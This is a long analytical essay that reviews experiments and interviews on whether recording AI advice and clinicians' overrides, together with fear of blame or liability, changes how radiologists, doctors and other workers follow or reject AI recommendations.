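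In Haduong and Smith's first experiment, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong about half the time, and didn't tell the workers how accurate it was. Some workers expected a fixed payment. Others expected to lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake on eight "high-stakes" reviews, and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake on eight "low-stakes" reviews. Three high-stakes mistakes would eliminate the $2 bonus, but eight low-stakes mistakes would still leave 20 cents of the $1 bonus.

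Haduong and Smith analysed data from 85 workers. Compared with fixed pay, high stakes made workers very slightly more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but no better at resisting wrong advice. On low-stakes reviews, workers resisted wrong advice less often than those with fixed pay.

The researchers conclude that pressure helps people use AI advice more appropriately. When the advice was wrong, high stakes helped compared with low stakes, but not compared with fixed pay. Overall accuracy was 48 per cent with fixed pay and 49 per cent with possible losses, about what people would get by guessing.

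People seem more willing to admit doubt when money is at stake. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer a question, and AI advice made them much less likely to do so. Higher stakes made them somewhat more likely to decline, but did not cancel the effect of the advice. In the fourth experiment, higher stakes also increased the number of correct answers, but only among people who had AI advice. A log that only let people agree or override would give them no way to record this kind of doubt.

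### An evaluator who sees how often people follow the AI

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) varied whether an evaluator could see how much workers relied on AI, which makes the experiment much closer to a decision log. Almog hired 450 US freelancers to categorise images. They chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They knew that a human-resources specialist would review anonymous profiles of their work, and that 30 per cent of them would be offered the same job again at double pay.

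For workers in the control group, the specialist would see only the share of their final answers that were correct. For those in the comparison group, the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to favour people likely to be accurate in another session of the same task, with the same kind of AI help.

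| What the evaluator would see | Answers switched to match the AI | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy and reliance on AI | 26.2% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible did worse. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. They rejected more of the AI's advice overall, but became no better at choosing when to follow it. This is the overcorrection that Laux and Ruschemeier worried about.

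For every 100 images, workers switched about four fewer times and got nearly three fewer right, so most of the switches they avoided would have corrected a mistake.

Both groups had the same financial reason to be accurate and expected the same evaluator to judge their accuracy, so neither pay nor accountability for results can explain the difference. Almog attributes it to workers' worry about how they would look, and tested this by letting them choose whether public feedback on their profile should stress their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more or less than average, the share who chose confidence more than doubled.

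Almog tried to remove this worry by telling a further group of workers that the specialist knew they had been carefully selected and had a good track record, but they still avoided the AI. When Almog rehired some workers to rate others, they marked people down for using it, although their own pay depended only on the future accuracy of the person they were paired with. On average, three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

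The workers' fear was therefore realistic, but their response may still have been a mistake. By the averages in the table, three more switches would have produced about two more correct answers, which would have raised these ratings more than the switches lowered them. This calculation is rough and assumes that the specialists shared the other workers' dislike of relying on AI.

Almog's results seem to contradict the prediction that a visible record makes people conform to the AI. But the results fit Tetlock's account of known audiences if the freelancers expected the evaluator to value independence rather than agreement with the AI.

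Unlike a typical log, the profiles also showed how often a worker changed an answer they had first given independently, which Hall's log does not record. The freelancers did not have to explain any single decision or risk blame for harming a patient.

### Using an algorithm to look objective

In other situations, relying on an algorithm can make a decision easier to defend. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to imagine they owned a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on a business loan application, which the researchers treated as the setting with more accountability because an outsider would review the estimate.

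Participants made an estimate, received advice from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured the "weight of advice", which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says $300,000, hears $340,000 and settles on $330,000 has a weight of advice of 0.75.

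When participants did not know how accurate the advisor was, they relied more on the algorithm for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people want to look objective when others will review their work, and see algorithms as less biased. In another experiment on loan applications, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate.

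Information about accuracy changed this pattern. Some participants learned that the advisor had a high but imperfect accuracy rate, which made them rely more on the human in both settings. It also made them rely more on the algorithm when deciding whether to sell, but this effect was much smaller for the loan application. The researchers' explanation is that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the algorithm's mistakes.

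The two settings differed in more than accountability. A loan applicant may want a high figure, while someone thinking of selling needs a realistic price. The weight of advice also measures only how far people moved toward the advice, so it can't show whether they rejected wrong advice more often than right advice.

Almog's freelancers may have differed because of what the reader was judging. The freelancers were trying to show that they deserved more work, and relying on AI could make them look unsure of themselves. A loan applicant wants the bank to trust a number, and citing a neutral source may help. A radiologist's log could create both pressures, since a hospital might use it to assess the doctor overall and to investigate a particular decision.

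People may also follow an algorithm selectively. For example, a benefits officer who is prejudiced against a minority might accept fraud warnings about its members and dismiss similar warnings about everyone else. In a survey experiment in the Netherlands, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched their stereotypes. They designed a follow-up, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, to test whether this tendency weakens when people know in advance that they will be held accountable. The conference abstract states this hypothesis but gives no result.

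The total number of overrides would not show whether accountability made decisions fairer. Suppose an officer receives 50 warnings about members of the minority and 50 equally reliable warnings about other people, and dismisses 2 from the first group and 18 from the second. If accountability led the officer to dismiss 10 from each group instead, the decisions would be fairer, but the log would still contain 20 overrides.

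*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), a registered trial, could help separate features that earlier experiments combined. In the first experiment, participants forecast product demand. Some are told that they are responsible for the AI tool's errors, while others are told that an analytics team is. A second experiment will separately vary who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The researchers plan to recruit about 400 people for each experiment and measure how much weight they give the AI's advice and how accurate their forecasts are. The registry listed the trial as ongoing in April 2026, with an end date in December 2027.

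### The effort of flagging an error

People may also stop overriding an AI system simply because it takes more work than agreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 participants, who checked whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They could accept each value or flag it as wrong. Some participants also had to type in the correct value when they flagged an error.

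The extra step made people correct the AI less often and accept more of its wrong values. Nobody threatened them with blame or questioned their reasons, so effort alone can produce what looks in a log like conformity with the AI. Neither a bonus for high accuracy nor the accuracy of the AI's first few suggestions made a meaningful difference. People's attitudes to AI best predicted their performance, and sceptics caught errors more reliably.

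Extra effort might stop reviewers from flagging the errors they are less sure of. Suppose a reviewer values catching an error at 10 points and flagging takes 1 point of effort. Flagging is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is wrong is above 10 per cent. If typing raises the effort to 4 points, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. The reviewer will then keep quiet about a suspicion that has a 20 per cent chance of being right, although a hospital would want to hear such a suspicion about a possible tumour. By the same calculation, a bonus should have made people flag more errors. It had no meaningful effect, which suggests that they did not weigh effort against benefit this neatly.

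Hall's compulsory reason for overrides creates a similar imbalance, though explaining a doubt is different from finding the right number in a table. A hospital could measure the effect of the effort of writing a reason by comparing software that asks for no reasons, software that asks for a reason only when the doctor overrides the AI, and software that asks for equally long reasons for overrides and agreements. If only the research team could read the reasons, fear of a supervisor would be unlikely to explain any difference in overrides. The hospital could then repeat the comparison with a named supervisor reading the reasons, to see how much expecting to be questioned adds to the effect.

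## Radiologists told that the AI result would be kept or deleted

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing a decision log than Almog's study, in which an evaluator could see how much freelancers relied on an AI, but there were no patients or medical records. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists either that an AI's results would stay in the patient's file or that the company would delete them.

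Six radiologists each read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray, they said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first session had no AI. In each of the others, they believed they were testing a different AI program, which labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". Atalay had actually chosen the labels, which were the same each time. Of these labels, 78 were right and 12 were wrong, with 8 cancer-free X-rays labelled "abnormal" and 4 X-rays showing cancer labelled "normal".

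Before the "deleted" session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's feedback would not stay in the patient's file. Before the "kept" session, the researchers said that they would keep both the AI's feedback and the radiologists' responses, and that in a clinic the feedback would go into the file. The last session was another "kept" session, in which a box also marked the suspicious area on films labelled abnormal.

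The radiologists expected to be evaluated in every session. The researchers told them that Bernstein and Atalay, the vice chair of research, would compare the radiologists' performance, and showed them a sample score sheet with the correct answers and each radiologist's mistakes in red. In the kept sessions, the sheet also listed the AI's results, with its mistakes in red. In the deleted session, that column contained only the words "not recorded", so the radiologists had reason to think that the evaluators could recognise an override only in the kept sessions.

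One radiologist doubted the cover story and had not noticed whether results were kept or deleted, so the researchers analysed the other five.

### Errors when the AI was wrong

A false positive here means recommending a CT scan for a patient without cancer, and a false negative means not recommending one for a patient with cancer. The table covers only the 12 films with wrong labels.

| | No AI | Result deleted | Result kept | Result kept, with box |
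|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives (8 films) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| False negatives (4 films) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

The false positive rate was 5.5 percentage points higher when the radiologists believed that the AI result would be kept (p = 0.03), and the false negative rate was 6.3 points higher (p = 0.13). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if that belief had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which is true here only for false positives.

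Wrong AI advice mattered much more than whether the AI result was kept. Even when the result was to be deleted, wrong advice was associated with a rise of 29.1 points in false positives and 24.0 points in false negatives. On these figures, deleting every AI result would remove only about a sixth of the extra false positives and a fifth of the extra false negatives.

Some of the rise in false negatives may not have been caused by the AI. According to their supplement, Bernstein and colleagues considered films for wrong labels if the group had read them more accurately in the session without AI. Part of that accuracy was probably luck, so a second reading might have produced more errors anyway. This does not affect the comparison between kept and deleted results, which used the same films.

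### About two readings out of forty

Five radiologists reading eight films make 40 readings per session, so the difference in false positives comes to

0.055 × 40 = 2.2 readings.

The difference in false negatives is about one reading out of 20. By comparison, wrong "abnormal" labels added about 12 false positives even when the radiologists believed the results would be deleted.

The published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't correspond exactly to whole numbers of readings. Even so, if all five radiologists had changed one answer each to match the AI, the gap would have been about 12.5 points. The observed gap could come from one radiologist changing two answers.

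The p-value of 0.03 looks surprisingly low for so small a difference. If only two answers changed, both towards the AI, and the record had no effect, each change would have been equally likely to go either way. Both would then go the same way half the time, giving a p-value of 0.5. The researchers' model uses more information than this rough check, but such models can understate uncertainty when the data come from only five people. The gap between kept results with and without a box was also 5.5 points, but its p-value was 0.19.

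The researchers also tested the record's effect on two kinds of error, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. A common correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the result for false positives would no longer be significant.

### Films on which the AI was right

Radiologists who are afraid to disagree on the record should also agree more often when the AI is right, because they don't know which labels are wrong. Readers can check this using the supplement.

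| AI label | Readings per session | Agreement, result deleted | Agreement, result kept | Change in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Abnormal", wrong | 40 | 80.5% | 86.0% | +2.2 |
| "Normal", wrong | 20 | 26.7% | 33.0% | +1.3 |
| "Abnormal", right | 205 | 94.7% | 95.1% | +0.8 |
| "Normal", right | 185 | 90.7% | 89.7% | −1.9 |

Radiologists agreed with the AI only two or three more times across all 450 readings when they were told its results would be kept. When the AI's label was correct, neither difference was close to significant (p = 0.98 and 0.99).

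Agreement with correct labels was already high, so it had little room to rise. But radiologists disagreed with wrong "abnormal" labels 14.0 per cent of the time when told the AI result would be kept, compared with 19.5 per cent when told it would be deleted, a fall of more than a quarter. A similar proportional fall in disagreement with correct "normal" labels would have produced about five more agreements, but there were about two fewer.

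The experiment gives little sign of a general shift towards agreement with the AI, but it was too small to rule one out. Knowing that the AI result would be kept might still affect radiologists' decisions when they are unsure and the AI's label is wrong. The effect would be smaller when the label is right, because a right label usually confirms what the radiologist already thinks.

### Fear of the record or trust in the AI

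Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI is legally safer when its result is on record. Co-author Grayson Baird says in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* that a doctor might be right in a hundred disagreements, but the one mistake in the file "can be used against you". The same group has since studied how mock jurors assign blame in such cases.

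The study did not measure fear of blame, and the errors do not clearly suggest it. A radiologist who dismisses an "abnormal" label leaves a stored warning that a lawyer could cite, whereas one who overrides a "normal" label usually risks only an unnecessary scan. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore increase false positives, but there is no obvious reason for it to increase false negatives. Both rose by similar amounts, although the rise in false negatives may be due to chance.

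A kept result may also have seemed more authoritative. The radiologists thought each session used a different program, and they might have assumed that a company willing to put its results in patients' files had a better product. The script for deleted results described the AI's feedback as "there to help you", which sounds more like a suggestion.

The experimenter also read each label aloud over a video call. For several films in the kept sessions, he said that the AI "in the patient's file" had called the film normal or abnormal. For several in the deleted session, he added that the result wouldn't be saved. He read labels aloud in both, so his presence alone can't explain the difference, but his wording might. Radiologists might also find it harder to contradict a label that a colleague has just read out than one on a screen.

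Confidence ratings offer a limited way to compare these explanations. If kept results seemed more authoritative, radiologists might have felt more confident when told the AI result would be kept. If they agreed only to protect themselves, they might have agreed more often without feeling more confident.

| Average confidence, out of 5 | No AI | Result deleted | Result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer labelled "normal" | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
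| Cancer-free film labelled "abnormal" | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The radiologists' confidence about the mislabelled cancers rose significantly only when they were told the AI result would be deleted. This fits self-protection slightly better, because they missed more of these cancers when told the result would be kept but did not report the same rise in confidence. The ratings for the cancer-free films lean the other way, but none differed significantly from the session without AI. The averages also mix radiologists who agreed with the AI and those who didn't, and all of them gave their ratings aloud to the experimenter.

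Only the kept script mentioned storing the radiologists' own responses, so some may have reacted to that rather than to the AI result being kept, though the sample score sheets listed their answers in every session. The sheets also showed the correct answers, which Hall's log often can't do. Including them could have made disagreement feel safer, because anyone who rightly overrode a kept result could expect the evaluators to notice.

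Session order probably explains little of the gap. Three of the five radiologists had the kept session first, and the other two had the deleted session first. If practice reduced the error rate by 5 points between sessions, this imbalance would raise the error rate for kept results by only 5 × (3/5 − 2/5) = 1 point compared with deleted results. Practice would have had to reduce the error rate by 27.5 points to explain the whole difference in false positives.

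### The box around the suspicious area

Session order is a more serious problem for judging the effect of the box, because the session with the box always came last. When results were kept, false negatives fell from 33.0 per cent without a box to 20.7 per cent with one (p = 0.04), a drop of two or three readings. These films had no box, because the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, which let them check the "normal" ones more carefully. But the radiologists were also reading the films for the fourth time, which may explain the drop instead.

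With the box, radiologists also made the correct decision on 97.8 per cent of the cancers that the AI had flagged, compared with 95.1 per cent without it. The researchers did not test the box when results would be deleted, so they can't say whether it would help as much without a lasting record.

A later experiment weakens the case that a box protects radiologists from wrong advice. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported in 2024 that doctors given wrong AI advice were right 23.6 per cent of the time with "local" explanations, which point to the relevant part of an image, and 26.1 per cent of the time with "global" explanations, which describe more generally how the AI reaches its answers. Local explanations did improve accuracy when the advice was right.

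### Whether the effect would be larger in practice

Bernstein and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understates the effects in clinical practice, because the radiologists in it could not be sued or harm a patient, and the films chosen were ones they were more likely to read correctly. Bernstein also told The Brown Daily Herald that in practice the AI will contradict radiologists on more ambiguous cases, where they are probably easier to mislead.

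The radiologists faced no real liability, which is a good reason to think that fear of the record could be stronger in a hospital. They were under some social pressure, however, because they expected a senior colleague to evaluate them and, judging by their initials, all six were co-authors of the paper.

The argument about easy films is weaker. Without AI, the radiologists recommended unnecessary scans for 51.4 per cent of the cancer-free films that later received wrong labels, compared with 22.7 per cent of the other cancer-free films, so the first group was already hard to read. The argument also concerns the influence of wrong advice and has little bearing on the additional effect of storing it.

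Other differences could make the effects smaller in practice. Radiologists often have a side view, the patient's history and older films, which can give them reason to reject a wrong AI result. Missing a cancer because they followed the AI also has real consequences. When a small experiment produces a barely significant result, the true effect is often smaller than the estimate, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

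Evidence from real hospitals is inconclusive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

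Real liability therefore did not make everyone agree with the AI. The fall in disagreement could mean that radiologists learned when the alerts were right, or that they became less critical. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did not compare rules for storing the results, so they can't show whether the record affected the radiologists' decisions.

Deleting AI results may soon be unrealistic. A consultation draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* describes systems that send AI results to a hospital's image archive and reporting software. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), the college also advises UK departments to track how often people and AI disagree. In the United States, the American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry that compares AI results with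 radiologists' reports and lets hospitals investigate mismatches.

Carey (2026), in *ECR*, describes a European congress session where some radiologists in the audience worried that a recorded disagreement with the AI could count against them. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, replied that trends matter more than single cases. If everyone disagrees with the AI, he said, the AI has a problem, but if only one radiologist keeps disagreeing, the problem may be that radiologist. This might reassure Hall about one override, but it could also give Hall a reason to override the AI about as often as everyone else does.

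### Later studies with more radiologists

No known study has replicated the comparison between kept and deleted results. Larger experiments support the finding that wrong advice misleads radiologists, but they did not vary whether the AI result was kept. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with simulated AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

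False alarms may not always mislead readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 experiment in which ten people read 60 mammograms, first without AI and then with a commercial tool. On cancer-free images where the AI raised a false alarm, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent with the tool. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists, by contrast, made more errors on films with false alarms. The commercial tool gave a suspicion score for each marked area, which may have helped readers dismiss weak alarms. When the AI missed a cancer, however, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less.

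In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that experiments in which several radiologists read the same cases in different ways take a lot of time and money. He mentions related projects under way but does not mention a repeat of this comparison.

### An experiment that would isolate logging

A better test would store every radiologist's name and decision. It would vary only whether the AI's output is also stored and whether the head of department or an outside research team reads the entries. If radiologists fear blame, storing the output should increase agreement with the AI mainly when the head of department reads the entries. If a stored output seems more authoritative, agreement should rise by about the same amount with either reader.

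All the radiologists would use the same AI, learn the same facts about its accuracy and see its results only on a screen. The researchers would report agreement separately for right and wrong advice. Some weeks later, the radiologists would reread a random selection of the films in confidence. If their confidential answers differed from their recorded ones more often when the head of department read the recorded answers, that would suggest they had suppressed some disagreement.

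Such an experiment would need far more than 40 readings of falsely flagged films. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 80.5 to 86.0 per cent at the usual 0.05 threshold, each of two groups would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.805 × 0.195 + 0.860 × 0.140) ÷ 0.055² ≈ 720 readings.

With eight such films per person, that means 90 radiologists in each group. The study would need more if each person's answers tend to resemble one another, and more still to test whether the effect depends on who reads the log. It would need fewer if each radiologist read films under both conditions. Recruiting on this scale is possible, since *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 227 radiologists.

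A hospital could run part of the test under real liability by doing it during normal work. It would keep the AI's output in every patient's file, but send the list of disagreements to the software developer in some randomly chosen months and to the head of department in the others. The radiologists would know in advance who would read the list. Any difference in how often they overrode the AI would show the effect of who reads it, but the hospital would still need follow-up scans or an independent panel to learn which overrides were right.

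## The blame doctors expect when they disagree with AI

Bernstein and colleagues' 2023 experiment did not measure doctors' fear of blame. Researchers have interviewed doctors about this fear and tested whether observers judge a doctor more harshly for overriding an AI. None of this work shows that fear changed a diagnosis, because the doctors only described their fears and the observers only said how they would judge an invented case.

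Doctors fear blame for disagreeing with the AI because wrongly overriding it leaves a dismissed warning in the log. If they instead follow the AI into a mistake, they can point out that the AI made it too.

Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*. One interviewee gave the example of an AI that flags a patient as a suicide risk. The doctor talks to the patient and sees no immediate danger, but the patient later dies by suicide. The interviewee wondered whether the flag would make the doctor liable. A psychiatrist in the study doubted that following the AI would be safer, because a doctor who trusted it and lost a patient would still be at fault.

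### Agreeing on purpose

In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) use the term "algorithmic deference" for cases in which clinicians follow an AI even though they do not over-trust it. They worry that doctors will do this to shield themselves from liability. This deference is conscious, unlike automation bias, which is unreflective.

For example, the AI might recommend insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor concludes that the patient should try diet and exercise for another three months, but prescribes insulin anyway because nobody is likely to criticise that decision.

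Doctors are most likely to defer to AI when its advice seems second-best but defensible. Few would give a plainly dangerous treatment to protect themselves, since they would be blamed for that too. Lawton and colleagues expect most disagreements with AI to involve defensible advice, because the advice will rarely be obviously wrong.

The researchers' own evidence comes from 21 British hospital doctors who held mock consultations with actors. They had written the AI's output in advance, and some of it contradicted clinical guidance. One doctor reported feeling "slightly under pressure" to start insulin, and would probably have continued with lifestyle changes if the AI had not been there.

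The doctor seems to have deferred to the AI, but did not say that the pressure came from fear of blame. Others said that the AI made them doubt themselves, and a doctor who changes course because the AI might be right is not acting to protect themselves. The AI's advice in this scenario also matched clinical guidance, so any pressure pushed the doctor towards the recommended treatment.

The doctors mostly expected to be liable whether they followed the AI or not. In another scenario, the AI recommended a vaginal birth for a woman whose scar from an earlier caesarean made that dangerous. One doctor said that if she had followed the advice, a panel of experts would have blamed her for letting the AI sway her. Lawton and colleagues call such a clinician a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a system that other people designed.

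If doctors expect blame either way, the AI's agreement gives them little protection. Agreeing and disagreeing with the AI may differ more in how hard the decision is to explain than in whether doctors expect blame. Lawton and colleagues argue that after a bad outcome, an override is an obvious thing to question, and the doctor has to justify it.

### Doctors' views of the record

Doctors disagree about whether a record would hurt or help them. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI to Support*, interviewed 20 British professionals, mostly GPs, about a planned tool for choosing treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. Three worried about the legal consequences of not following its recommendation. Two thought such tools could help them defend their treatment choices by better recording the reasons for them.

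These views are compatible, because a log can contain both a warning and a good reason for rejecting it. The numbers are weak evidence of how common either view is, because the 20 participants were volunteers, 18 of them had little or no experience of AI in health care, and those who raised neither point may still have had an opinion.

In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) showed ten doctors a mock-up of an AI that recommended drug doses, and asked what mistakes the computer and its users might make. They avoided prompting the doctors to talk about the law. One doctor worried about having to record whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. If the recorded reason was that the advice did not match guidelines, a lawyer could ask which guidelines, and how well the doctor knew them.

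However, most of the ten said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to extra liability. All ten also worried that doctors would rely on the AI without thinking, which could count as negligence. Fear of blame could therefore lead some doctors to follow the AI and others to ignore it.

Emergency doctors also raised the concern about stored recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), nine of them commented on designs for an AI that would help treat badly injured children. They worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with it, especially if the hospital kept its recommendations in the patient's record.

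The researchers then gave 35 clinicians from six hospital systems a series of timed cases, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Afterwards, some clinicians said that ignoring the AI in practice could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. A trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid of disagreeing with the AI in a real emergency.

Their answers in the experiment showed little sign of this fear. In 31 instances, clinicians saw a wrong recommendation after giving the right answer. They kept their answer in 29 of them and switched to the wrong one in two. But they answered anonymously and treated no real patients, so they had no blame to avoid.

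Larger surveys also suggest opinion is divided. Lawton and colleagues cite an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 British doctors, in which 54 per cent felt confident about ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

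### How mock jurors judge a missed brain bleed

Doctors' fears do not reliably predict how others would judge them. Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research in which doctors misunderstood their legal risk but changed their practice to reduce it. Bernstein and colleagues tested observers' judgments directly in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025.

Researchers asked members of the public to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality on a scan. One case had 652 participants and the other 682. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the problem or missed it too, with or without information about its error rate.

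Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What the mock jurors learned | Share siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

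Doctors are therefore right to expect more blame when they dismiss a correct warning. The evidence that blame falls when the AI makes the same mistake is weaker. Each version had about 130 participants if the groups were equal, so the standard error, a typical size for a chance difference, between the first two rows is

√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 130 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

The observed difference was also about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The rise when the AI found the bleed was about three times as large.

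Radiologists would face much of this blame even without AI. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and four of them show a bleed. A radiologist who overrides all 100 flags will miss four bleeds, and nearly three-quarters of mock jurors would side against the radiologist over each one. Without AI, 56 per cent would have done so, which means the flags increase that share by about a third.

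A radiologist who followed all 100 flags would avoid that blame, but 96 patients would have unnecessary further checks. If the AI calls a scan normal and the radiologist suspects a bleed, a radiologist trying to avoid blame has reason to disagree with the AI, because half of the mock jurors would still side against one who agreed with it and missed the bleed.

The percentages reflect individual opinions, not the chance of losing a lawsuit. Participants also judged only cases in which the radiologist was wrong, so they never saw overrides that spared a patient needless treatment, and such overrides rarely lead to lawsuits.

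### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

A doctor who follows an AI's advice to depart from standard care risks blame for doing so. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with American adults in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed her.

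Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,356 people after the researchers excluded about a third of respondents, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Including everyone gave similar results.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American malpractice cases often go to a jury.

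| Dose given | Doctor's response to AI | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overrode | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Overrode | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints the German doctors' third rating as 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.

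Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the treatment. In 2020, agreeing with the AI instead of overriding it raised the rating by

5.77 − 4.55 = 1.22 points for the standard dose, and
5.09 − 3.87 = 1.22 points for the unusual dose.

Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one added only 0.68 points (5.77 − 5.09) among doctors who agreed with the AI, and it added the same amount among those who overrode it. Participants therefore penalised doctors more for going against the AI than for going against normal practice.

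A doctor who overrode a recommendation for the standard dose went against both the AI and normal practice, and scored 1.90 points lower than a doctor who accepted it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, a doctor who overrode it scored only 0.54 points lower, because overriding meant returning to normal practice.

The AI's effect was much smaller among the Americans surveyed in 2023, at 0.42 points for either dose. The public may have become less impressed by AI, but the two samples may also have differed in other ways. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference between accepting and rejecting its advice in any of their three groups.

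The German doctors probably most resemble a senior colleague reading a log. They gave the highest ratings overall, but still rated doctors who agreed with the AI about half a point higher on average than those who gave the same dose against its advice. The effect looks larger for the unusual dose, though that difference could be chance.

Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so the ratings can't show whether agreement protects doctors or disagreement exposes them. The brain-bleed results suggest that the second effect is larger. The ratings are also milder than many doctors fear, since only one of the 16 averages was below the midpoint of 4.

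### What softens the judgments

Bernstein told AJMC that mock jurors were more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with the AI when they were told how often it makes mistakes. He suggests that people otherwise think of AI as magic and expect it to be right.

This explanation does not fully account for the fall from 50 to about 33 per cent in the table, because the radiologist in those versions had agreed with the AI. Participants in the 33 per cent group had learned the false omission rate, which is the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. If that figure was low, they may have concluded that a bleed missed by both the AI and the radiologist must have been hard to see.

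Whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result also affected blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a 2026 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which an AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, 75 per cent of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault. The figure was 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it.

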